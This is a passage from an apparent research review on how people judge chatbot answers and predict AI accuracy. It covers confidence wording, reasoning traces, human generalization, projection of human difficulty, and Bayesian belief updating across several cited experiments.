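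The effect also varies between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar game with bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Players relied on highly confident phrases 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They were also more willing to rely on hesitant phrases in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" so routinely that these may signal less doubt. When the researchers had GPT-4o express how certain it was, most of the phrases it used in Japanese were hesitant. Counting these phrases would overstate how well Japanese users were protected, because the players tended to discount them.

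Coloured highlighting seems to affect people differently from words. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some versions marked low-confidence passages in orange, and others also marked high-confidence passages in green. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it marks high or low confidence. However, nobody saw green without orange, so the experiment can't show that green highlighting alone lowers trust. Adding references raised trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or invented. Participants rated trust on a seven-point scale, partly for disputed questions such as the effect of gun control on crime, so the results don't measure belief error.

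### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Since people respond to wording, a chatbot could help them by expressing doubt whenever its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit without building such a system. Different participants had seen the same answer with different wording, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "I am not sure" when its confidence was 65% or lower and "I am sure" when it was above 75%. In these ratings, people's ECE fell and their AUC rose for all three models.

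The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results, which makes the benefit look larger. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, ECE was 0.20 and AUC was 0.65, both still better than with default explanations. But no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. Zhou and colleagues' findings suggest that people would interpret such a system's phrases differently as they got used to it.

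Better ratings did not lead to better decisions in this experiment. After rating the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, participants answered the question themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording did not improve their accuracy, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know the right one, though outside the laboratory they could look it up.

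The benefit of matched wording also depends on how accurate the model's internal confidence is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71, a typical value in published studies. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that current models, like people, are more confident on average than their accuracy justifies.

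The size of the calibration gap depends partly on how researchers set up the conversation in which they ask for the model's confidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models express more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears in the user's message.

### Newer models and medical advice

The three models that Steyvers and colleagues studied are now several generations old. People who overestimated them might underestimate a more accurate successor, but they may be no better at spotting its wrong answers. Several experiments have since tested how well people spot wrong answers, using yes-or-no judgements or rating scales rather than probabilities.

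In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. High-school graduates each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. The experiment had five versions, with 25 people in each. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it produces before it answers), a summary of that trace, or an explanation that another model wrote afterwards.

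| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60% | 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The results for reasoning traces don't fit this conclusion. People who saw the traces accepted many more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones, and they judged as many answers correctly overall (60%) as people who saw both sides. The drop from 54% to 47% in wrong answers accepted is promising but small, and could easily be due to chance.

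People can also tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones to some extent without being shown its uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays that showed a model's uncertainty at three levels of detail. The displays did not significantly change people's average confidence in the model's answers. With or without them, people were significantly more confident when the model was correct.

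In medicine, two studies reached almost opposite results. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians assess AI-generated answers to patients' questions from an online health forum. Lay people who did not know the source rated the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. The answers were of similar length, so length does not explain the similar ratings.

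In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people in German or English about 15 pieces of chatbot advice on chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. On average, 75% agreed that a piece of accurate advice was accurate, and 23% said the same of inaccurate advice. They were much better at telling good answers from bad than participants in the quiz experiments. However, some of the bad advice was easy to recognise, such as telling someone with worsening heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous. The most widely believed error was the suggestion that a headache with disturbed vision was probably eye strain or dehydration, which 36% considered accurate. The researchers themselves decided which advice was accurate, without a clinician's review.

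Denecke and Gabarron also found that people thought the chatbot sounded confident whether its wording was confident or tentative. This may be because advice sounded more confident to people when they already thought it was right. On a seven-point scale of how confident the chatbot sounded, all five pieces of inaccurate advice scored between 3.9 and 4.3, and all ten accurate pieces scored between 4.8 and 5.8. Participants in the quiz experiments knew less themselves and may have depended more on the wording.

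### What the ratings leave out

These results depend heavily on what people already know. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time if they said they knew the solution, and 47% of the time if they said they could not solve the problem. Steyvers and colleagues chose difficult questions partly so that the ratings would reflect the explanations more than people's prior knowledge. Their AUC of about 0.6 therefore applies to people who know little about the subject. People often consult a chatbot for that reason, but they may also ask about things they know well, such as a recipe they have cooked for years, and would probably spot a mistake there.

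Most participants had little reason to try hard. Steyvers and colleagues paid a fixed fee, and the points in the trivia game had no effect on players' pay. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement, yet people who saw only the answer were right 54% of the time, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the main reason for poor judgements. But someone asking about a sick child has far more at stake than 25 cents. Higher stakes may do little to help people judge an answer by reading it alone, but much more to make them check it.

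Steyvers and colleagues told the people who rated trivia answers not to look anything up, so their ratings are first impressions and cannot show how many false answers people would end up believing.

People's confidence in particular answers can also differ from what they believe about the product. In the trivia game, players rated the hesitant agent as less competent than the confident one (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5), and only 40% wanted to work with it again, against 74% for the confident agent. Yet they relied more on the hesitant agent's moderately certain phrases. Inferring their opinion of the agents from their reliance on those phrases would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

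Persuasive explanations could create a similar difference by making each answer look convincing while the reader's general opinion of the chatbot stays low. Experimenters could test for this by asking at the end how many of the 40 answers were correct. If Ruth's ratings average 85%, they imply 34 correct answers, but she might say 28, which is 70%. If the chatbot got 28 right, her belief error would be +15 points based on her ratings and zero based on her final estimate.

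## How people predict performance on questions they have not tried

A user has to decide whether to ask a chatbot a question before she sees the answer, and often she can judge only by how it handled other questions. If it correctly converts a recipe from ounces to grams, she may expect it to work out the cost per portion too. If it gets her train time wrong, she may stop asking it about buses. People make these inferences in fairly consistent ways, and they often reason about a chatbot as they would about a person. That can mislead them, because a language model may fail at tasks any adult can do and succeed at tasks few adults can.

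### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, described these inferences formally. Let *f* be a model and *x* a question. A person's belief that the model will answer *x* correctly is *b*(*x* | *f*), a number between 0 and 1. She then sees how the model responds to a different question, *x*′, and her belief about *x* becomes *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*). The *human generalization function* is the rule that takes her from the answer she has seen to a belief about the question she hasn't tried. Her belief changes by

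$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

Suppose Ruth thinks a model has a 70% chance of answering a percentage question correctly. She sees it fail a simple subtraction and lowers her estimate to 40%, so Δ is −0.3. If she had instead seen it fail a question about a television comedy, her estimate might have stayed at 70%, making Δ zero.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people's predictions about a language model change after they see an answer to another question. In an online survey, people estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and then gave a second estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

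In a pilot that paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed respondents more of those. The data show what kinds of pairs prompt people to generalize, but because of this selection they can't show how often people do so in everyday use.

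The inferences were fairly predictable. On 492 pairs held back for testing, BERT distinguished pairs that changed people's beliefs from pairs that did not with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. People were evidently responding to the content of the questions as well as their subject. They also seemed to change their beliefs more often after a wrong answer, where BERT predicted a change 46% of the time, compared with 32% after a right one.

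### How a more capable model can serve its users worse

On a fixed set of questions, a model that correctly answers everything another model does, and more, must score at least as well. This is not guaranteed when people choose the questions. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can only do arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

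Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. She recognises that the first model is limited, so she gives it only the arithmetic and gets all 100 answers right. She sees the second model succeed at advanced calculus and concludes that it can do any mathematics, so she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The more capable model solves twice as many problems, but its accuracy on the questions she gave it is 67% instead of 100%. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her, she would have been better off with the weaker model.

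To find out whether real models had this problem, the researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, and compared those beliefs with the performance of eight models. They scored each pair of questions as follows:

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers the new question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the estimated belief, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who weighs mistakes this way should use the model only when her belief is at least α/(1+α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers then divided each model's average score by the highest score it could have reached.

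At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 ranked first (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, ranked last (0.466). At the 99% threshold, Alpaca ranked first (0.392) and GPT-4 last (0.379). All eight models are now outdated, so the ranking no longer matters, but the likely reason for it still could. A better model gets the first question right more often, which raises people's expectations of its other answers, including the wrong ones.

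The reversal is weaker evidence than it appears. The eight scores at the 99% threshold are within 0.013 of each other. They depend almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions each model gets wrong, and dividing by each model's own maximum removes any advantage from making fewer mistakes. GPT-4 came last because the simulated users were slightly more confident about the questions it failed than about the ones Alpaca failed (a little over 60% on average in both cases). Its rank does not show that a cautious person would have received more wrong answers from it.

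Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison with human answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Respondents knew that some answers came from people and others from AI, but not which were which. Their confidence about the next question tracked actual accuracy more closely when a human had given the answers. The same habits of inference apparently worked better for predicting people's performance than models' performance.

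### Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation, which they call human projection. People know roughly how hard a task is for humans but not how hard it is for an AI system, so they use the first as a guide to the second. The difficulty that a person perceives for the AI is

$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

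where δᴴ is the task's difficulty for humans, δᴬ is its real difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Dreyfuss and Raux also assume that people think of ability in a subject as a single scale. On that view, failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability, because even weak solvers usually manage it. Failing a hard problem is much weaker evidence, and solving one is a strong sign of high ability.

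They tested this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests, and measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT they used got just over 82% right, but a problem's difficulty for humans barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

A group of 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems at 80% on average, an overall belief error of only about −2 points. Their estimates fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's accuracy stayed near 80%. They therefore overestimated it by about 10 points on easy problems and underestimated it by about 15 on hard ones, and these errors largely offset each other in the average. A separate group correctly predicted that other people would do worse on harder problems.

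Participants then saw the result on one problem and revised their estimate for another, which was always hard. Dreyfuss and Raux's regression implies that a failure on an easy problem, which 9% of adults got wrong, lowered estimates of ChatGPT by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, which 77% got wrong. Success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than success on an easy one.

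In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux said that projection leads people to "overreact" to both. The paper itself takes no position on whether projection is an error. For someone who knows little about an AI system, human difficulty may be a better starting point than none.

The extra penalty for easy mistakes also appears outside mathematics. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that marked people near railway tracks. Missing a barely visible person lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing an easily visible person lowered it by about 12 points more.

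Mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make can also put people off using a chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations with a parenting chatbot, including two in which it had misunderstood the question. If asked for the best brand of car seat, for example, a chatbot might explain where to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a human could more easily have made the first mistake. Among participants who had not already known the website, 49% of those who saw the more human misunderstandings chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the less human ones.

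A chatbot's presentation may affect how much people project. In another of their experiments, an AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. After a training phase of 60 problems, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds when it had a human name, "Morgan", and a human-like logo. Only 15% did so when the researchers described it as a black box. The experiment had 117 participants, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

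### How uneven the models are

Projection is harmless if the same questions are hard for models and people. Researchers often call AI ability "jagged" because it doesn't follow the human pattern. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes how a model can be good at a subject overall but fail on parts of it that users find hard to predict, and how a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

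Problems that are hard for people still tend to be hard for models. *RIDE* (2025) tested 35 models on 2,000 mathematics problems and found a correlation of −0.52 between the problems' difficulty for humans and the models' accuracy. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of similar strength, 0.52, between human and model performance on 19 combinations of task and language. The correlation was close to zero for the mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux gave to ChatGPT, so those problems may be an unusually bad case for projecting human difficulty onto a model. But *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that models marking schoolchildren's short answers did not reliably struggle with the items on which human markers disagreed.

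A moderate correlation leaves room for large exceptions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test with Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. That result would have pleasantly surprised a user. A model's weakness at something easy is more dangerous because the user has no reason to check the answer.

Suppose Ruth's neighbour solves a difficult physics problem for her. She then shows him a photograph of the tangled cables behind her television and asks which one leads to the lamp. She is almost certain that he can tell her, and she is right to be, because people learn to follow a line with their eyes long before they learn physics. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested similar visual tasks, such as tracing a rope through its crossings or counting the fields in an aerial photograph. Three people answered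 an average of 96.1% correctly.

Ruth now gives the same physics problem to Claude Fable 5. It also solves the problem, and she draws the same conclusion about the cables. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% of the visual tasks right, although it led most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% right. In the notation above, *x*′ is the physics problem and *x* is the photograph. A belief of 0.96 about *x* is correct for the neighbour, but a belief error of about +93 points for the model.

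Zhang and colleagues suspect the models fail because they encode an image once and then reason from that encoding, whereas a person keeps looking back at the image. AI agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs got between 25% and 51% right. The test dates from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

Models can also have different gaps in their knowledge than people do. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people did about equally well either way. A quiz player who knows one such answer probably knows others, but users should be slower to assume this about a model that gets one right.

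People seem to expect an AI's performance to vary less between types of question than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found this when they had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics and estimate how well an AI or another person had done. Beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over to new tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people whose estimate of an AI's accuracy was 10 points higher after one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the tasks were as different as checking grammar and planning a trip.

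### Measuring belief with bids

Contrary to expectations, an experiment with money at stake did not find that errors on easy tasks reduced people's reliance on an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks did. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

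The bidding followed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which economists designed so that people do best by bidding what something is worth to them. After a participant bids, a computer draws a random price. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she uses the tool and pays the price rather than her bid. If her bid is lower, she pays nothing and gets no chance of the reward.

Suppose Ruth thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success. A 60% chance of 50 cents is worth 30 cents on average. If she bids 40 cents and the price is 35, she pays 35 cents for something worth 30. If she bids 20 cents and the price is 25, she misses the chance to buy it for less than it is worth. Only a bid of 30 cents protects her from both mistakes, so dividing her bid by 50 cents gives her belief. The last column of the table shows the average bids divided by 50 cents.

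| Errors seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Belief implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| Three | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| Five | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

People who saw the tool make more errors bid less, as expected, but those who saw it succeed nine times out of ten bid as if it would succeed about half the time. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and may have doubted their ability. Some may also have disliked gambling or not wanted the extra work. The calculation gives a person's belief about the tool only if none of this affects their bid, so the bids are better for comparing groups than for estimating how wrong people's beliefs are.

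People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.161).

### Why the results may differ

The two experiments may not conflict. Dreyfuss and Raux's results imply that failing an easy question lowers predicted performance by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. With a 50-cent reward, that difference is worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues found a difference of about 1 cent with a standard error of about 1 cent, so a true difference of 2.5 cents is within the margin of error. They had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, which is nearly as large as the drop in bids between people who saw one error and people who saw five. Their experiment is good evidence against a large effect on bids but can't rule out a small one.

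If the difference between the studies is real, the different tasks could explain it. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, and most adults could probably draw any of them given time, so an AI that fails at seven boxes may look almost as incompetent as one that fails at three. Dreyfuss and Raux's easy and hard problems differed much more in difficulty.

Participants in the diagram experiment could also see a pattern, because they saw the ten attempts in order of difficulty, with the errors all at one end. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one result. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange errors if they can tell where to expect them. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid low on those and high on complex ones. Her average bid might then match that of someone who saw the tool fail only on complex diagrams, although the two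 would disagree about nearly every diagram. Comparing average bids would miss this, but the data are public, so researchers could analyse the bids on simple and complex diagrams separately.

Errors on easy tasks may also change what people say more than how much they pay. Anthis and colleagues found that difficulty significantly affected how participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". But those ratings concern AI in general, not the diagram tool, and the parents' choice of links suggests that strange mistakes can affect behaviour too.

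Familiarity with AI may also matter. Anthis and colleagues found that among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. They found no such difference among more frequent readers and viewers, who may already have heard that AI fails at simple things. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran their belief experiment in December 2023, when fewer people had much experience of chatbots. However, the subgroup result from Anthis and colleagues came from an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so it needs a fresh test.

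A larger experiment could separate these explanations by asking the same people for both a probability and a bid on each new task. If the measure is responsible, easy errors will lower the probabilities but not the bids. The effect will appear mainly among newcomers if familiarity is responsible. Anthis and colleagues propose making some errors hard to predict, for example by linking them to unusual characters in the labels or scattering them at random, to test whether a visible pattern matters. They expect people to bid less when they can't see a pattern, and think this will affect bids more than whether the errors fall on easy tasks.

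*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) gives some support to that expectation. When the researchers used algorithms they thought people would grasp easily, 61% of participants formed a largely or completely correct mental model, compared with less than 1% for other algorithms. People rarely had trouble applying a correct model once they had found it. But 8% of participants correctly predicted at least 80% of an algorithm's behaviour using a mental model that had little or nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Experimenters who want to know whether people have understood a chatbot's weaknesses should therefore also ask them to explain their predictions.

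## How beliefs move after each success or failure

Suppose Ruth expects her chatbot to get 80% of her questions right, and it then gives her the wrong train time. Her estimate should fall, but by less the more experience she has with the chatbot. The error should lower her estimate a lot if she has used the chatbot only twice, but hardly at all if she has checked hundreds of its answers.

The experiments on generalization mostly showed people one result, or a batch of results, and then asked for a prediction. To track how a belief changes, researchers have to ask the same person for an estimate after every outcome. They also need a rule for how much each outcome should change the belief.

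### Thirty outcomes and thirty reports

Biswas and colleagues collected this kind of record from 240 American adults, who carried their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned day trips and answered questions about photographs, all with help from what looked like a single AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right for 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the photograph questions. The order of the tasks varied from person to person.

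Each task had ten trials. Before the first one, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to answer the next item correctly. On each trial, they answered themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one. They then gave a new estimate, for a total of 7,200.

The researchers had set the assistant's accuracy on each task, so they could calculate the error in participants' beliefs directly from these reports, which isn't possible with most survey answers. Participants' first estimates reflected their general attitudes as well as the task. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation was associated with a first estimate about 8 points higher.

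### How far a belief should move

The researchers compared people's reports with a benchmark based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. It treats the assistant as having a fixed but unknown accuracy *p*, much as a bent coin has a fixed chance of landing heads. A beta distribution describes how plausible Ruth finds each possible value of *p*:

$$f(p) \propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

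Here α and β work like counts of the successes and failures she has already seen. Her belief *b*₀ is the mean of the distribution, α/(α+β). Their sum, *n*₀ = α + β, is her *prior strength*, the weight of that belief measured in past answers.

The probability of a correct answer is *p*, so after a success Bayes' rule multiplies the distribution by *p*, which adds one to α. After an error it multiplies by 1 − *p*, which adds one to β. After *s* successes and *f* failures, her belief should therefore be

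$$b = \frac{n_0 b_0 + s}{n_0 + s + f}$$

Statisticians call this the Beta–Bernoulli model, because a Bernoulli trial has two possible outcomes. If Ruth's belief is 0.80 and its strength is 10, it is as if she had seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. Another right answer would raise her belief to 9/11, or 0.818, while a wrong answer instead would lower it to 8/11, or 0.727.

The failure moves her belief four times as far as the success (7.3 points versus 1.8) because she expected a success. So people who react more strongly to a chatbot's errors than to its correct answers are not necessarily biased.

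A person can also follow the rule perfectly and still be badly wrong. If Ruth brings the same belief to the grammar task and sees three right answers in ten, she should end at (8 + 3)/20, or 55%. The assistant's accuracy is 30%, so her belief error is still +25 points. The benchmark tests whether she changes her belief by the right amount, given where it started.

### Inferring strength from an imaginary error

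Two people who both say 80% may have very different prior strengths, so Biswas and colleagues asked an extra question before each task. Participants imagined that the assistant's next answer was incorrect and said what chance they would then give the answer after that. Suppose Ruth says she would drop from 80% to 70%. According to the formula,

$$\frac{0.80\,n_0}{n_0 + 1} = 0.70, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_0 = \frac{0.70}{0.80 - 0.70} = 7$$

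If she had said 79%, her strength would be 79, and a single error would barely change her belief. If she had said 40%, her strength would be 1.

The researchers also asked about an imaginary correct answer. A strength of 7 implies that Ruth's estimate would rise from 80% to 82.5%. If she says 90% instead, that implies a strength of 1, and her two replies contradict each other. Many people gave replies that did not fit the model. In the main version of the benchmark, the researchers could estimate a strength for 440 of the 720 combinations of a person and a task. They assigned a strength of 10 to another 216 and left out the other 64. About a third of the cases they kept therefore use an assumed strength, although assigning 5 or 20 instead of 10 made almost no difference to the main result.

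### Half the expected change

On trial *t*, the rule says that a belief should change by

$$\Delta b_t^{\text{Bayes}} = \frac{y_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

where *y*ₜ is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *m*ₜ₋₁ is the belief the rule gave just before. Biswas and colleagues estimated how much people's reports changed for each point of change in the benchmark. A slope of 1 would mean that people followed the rule on average, and a slope of 0.5 that they moved half as far.

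The slope was 0.52 when the researchers used only people with consistent replies to the imaginary outcomes, and 0.47 when they relaxed this requirement. After an error that should lower an estimate from 80 to about 73, people would report about 76 on average. Psychologists have described this underreaction, which they call conservatism, since the 1960s.

The same average could arise if everybody moved half as far as they should, or if some people moved the full distance and others did not move at all. In August 2026, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, went back to the data to separate these possibilities. They found that 67.3% of reports were exactly the same as the one before, and 76.4% differed from it by less than five points. The slope rose as they removed unchanging reports:

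| Reports included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All those with a benchmark | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Excluding runs of ten reports that a flat line described best | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only runs with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617 to 0.835 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

Much of the apparent conservatism therefore comes from reports that did not change. People changed their reports more often when an outcome was further from their estimate. If a random third of reports had changed instead, the overall slope would have been only about 0.31.

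### Why the changed reports can mislead

Biswas and colleagues argue that the slope of 0.949 does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all, because the researchers selected these reports based on the same thing they were measuring.

Suppose an error should lower everybody's estimate by 7 points, the benchmark. Six people privately lower theirs by 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 points, but they move the slider only for a change of 5 or more. The average reported change is 3.5 points across all six people, half the benchmark, and 7 points among the three who moved the slider, equal to the benchmark. Neither figure matches the average change in belief, which is 5 points. If the other three were persuaded to use the slider, they would report drops of 2, 3 and 4 points, not 7, because their beliefs changed least.

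Rounding can also hide learning. Suppose Ruth starts at 80% with a strength of 10, sees four correct answers in a row and follows the rule exactly. Her belief rises to 81.8%, 83.3%, 84.6% and then 85.7%. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she reports 80, 80, 80 and 90. Her first three reports stay at 80 although her belief rose each time, and the fourth looks like a large overreaction to a single success.

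Tired or bored participants may also leave the slider alone. People changed about 37% of their reports in the first three trials of a task and between 29% and 33% later on. The drop could reflect fatigue, but the benchmark's steps also shrink as outcomes accumulate, so a careful learner would make smaller and rarer changes too.

Rounding probably can't account for the people who never changed a report within any of the three tasks. The outcomes they saw were about as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates were an average of 29.5 points away from the assistant's accuracy at the start of a task and just as far away at the end, while other people's average distance fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Someone who only rounded would normally have changed a report at some point, for example after watching an assistant she rated at 80% get seven out of ten grammar items wrong. These people either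 did not learn or did not report what they had learned. A follow-up question asking whether their estimate had gone up, gone down or stayed exactly the same would help distinguish the two.

### Telling people how accurate an AI is

People can also learn how accurate an AI is by being told. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested this in an experiment with 377 people in the United States. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice.) Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. An AI assistant, which was an age-estimation program rather than a chatbot, then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a $6 bonus.

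Half the participants received no information about the AI. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time and did better than most humans. Each piece of their advice also came with a reminder that the AI correctly classified about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. At the end, both groups estimated how often the AI had been right.

| | Actual accuracy | Average estimate, informed group | Average estimate, uninformed group |
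|---|---|---|---|
| All advice | 76.3% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| When the advice was "Over 21" | 73.3% | 70.9% | 65.1% |
| When the advice was "Under 21" | 80.0% | 62.2% | 58.3% |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. People who had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time still put its accuracy at 68% on average, a belief error of −8 points. But the information did bring individual estimates closer to the AI's actual accuracy. They were off by an average of 13.8 points in the informed group and 18.4 in the other group. The group averages don't show this difference because high and low estimates offset each other.

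In the last row, participants may have confused two percentages. The test used 80 faces of people under 21 and 80 of older people. The AI labelled 56 of the younger people "Under 21", which is the 70% that participants read about, but it also gave that label to 14 of the older people. Its "Under 21" advice was therefore right 56 times out of 70, or 80% of the time. Participants could not have worked out the 80% because they did not know that half the people were under 21. However, the uninformed group underestimated this figure even more, so confusion cannot be the whole explanation.

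The information made no meaningful difference to how people used the advice. Across both groups, people left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time, mostly when the advice matched their own view. That rate is even higher than in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, despite the payment for accuracy. But an unchanged estimate is often reasonable here, because someone already sure that a face is over 21 learns little from an AI that agrees.

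People who had been almost certain changed their estimates the most when the advice contradicted them. Those who put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%, while those who started between 40% and 50% raised theirs by only about 8 points. If the advice is treated as independent evidence with the AI's actual success rates, Bayes' rule gives almost the reverse pattern. The first group should have risen to about 7%, and someone at 45% should have risen by about 24 points. People in the first group were probably less certain than their estimates implied, which is another reason not to read slider positions as exact beliefs.

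These estimates were about faces, and only the questions at the end were about the AI. Ruth could accept the advice on one photograph without changing her opinion of the assistant. However, Kovach and colleagues found that participants who thought the AI more accurate also gave its advice more weight.

### After a confident error

An error may reduce trust more if the system sounded certain. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) describe an early experiment on this with a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw 60 questions with made-up premises, so they could not know or look up the answers. Each question came with the system's answer and a percentage for its confidence, which was usually higher when the answer was right. Participants judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement,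 and then learned whether they were right.

One group saw the system get questions 11 to 15 wrong while showing confidence of 70% to 100%. These people bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no such errors. A third group saw five correct answers with confidence below 40%. Their bets fell less, but they later earned only 4.2 cents per question, close to the 4.0 cents earned by the people who saw confident errors. The group that saw neither problem earned 5.2 cents.

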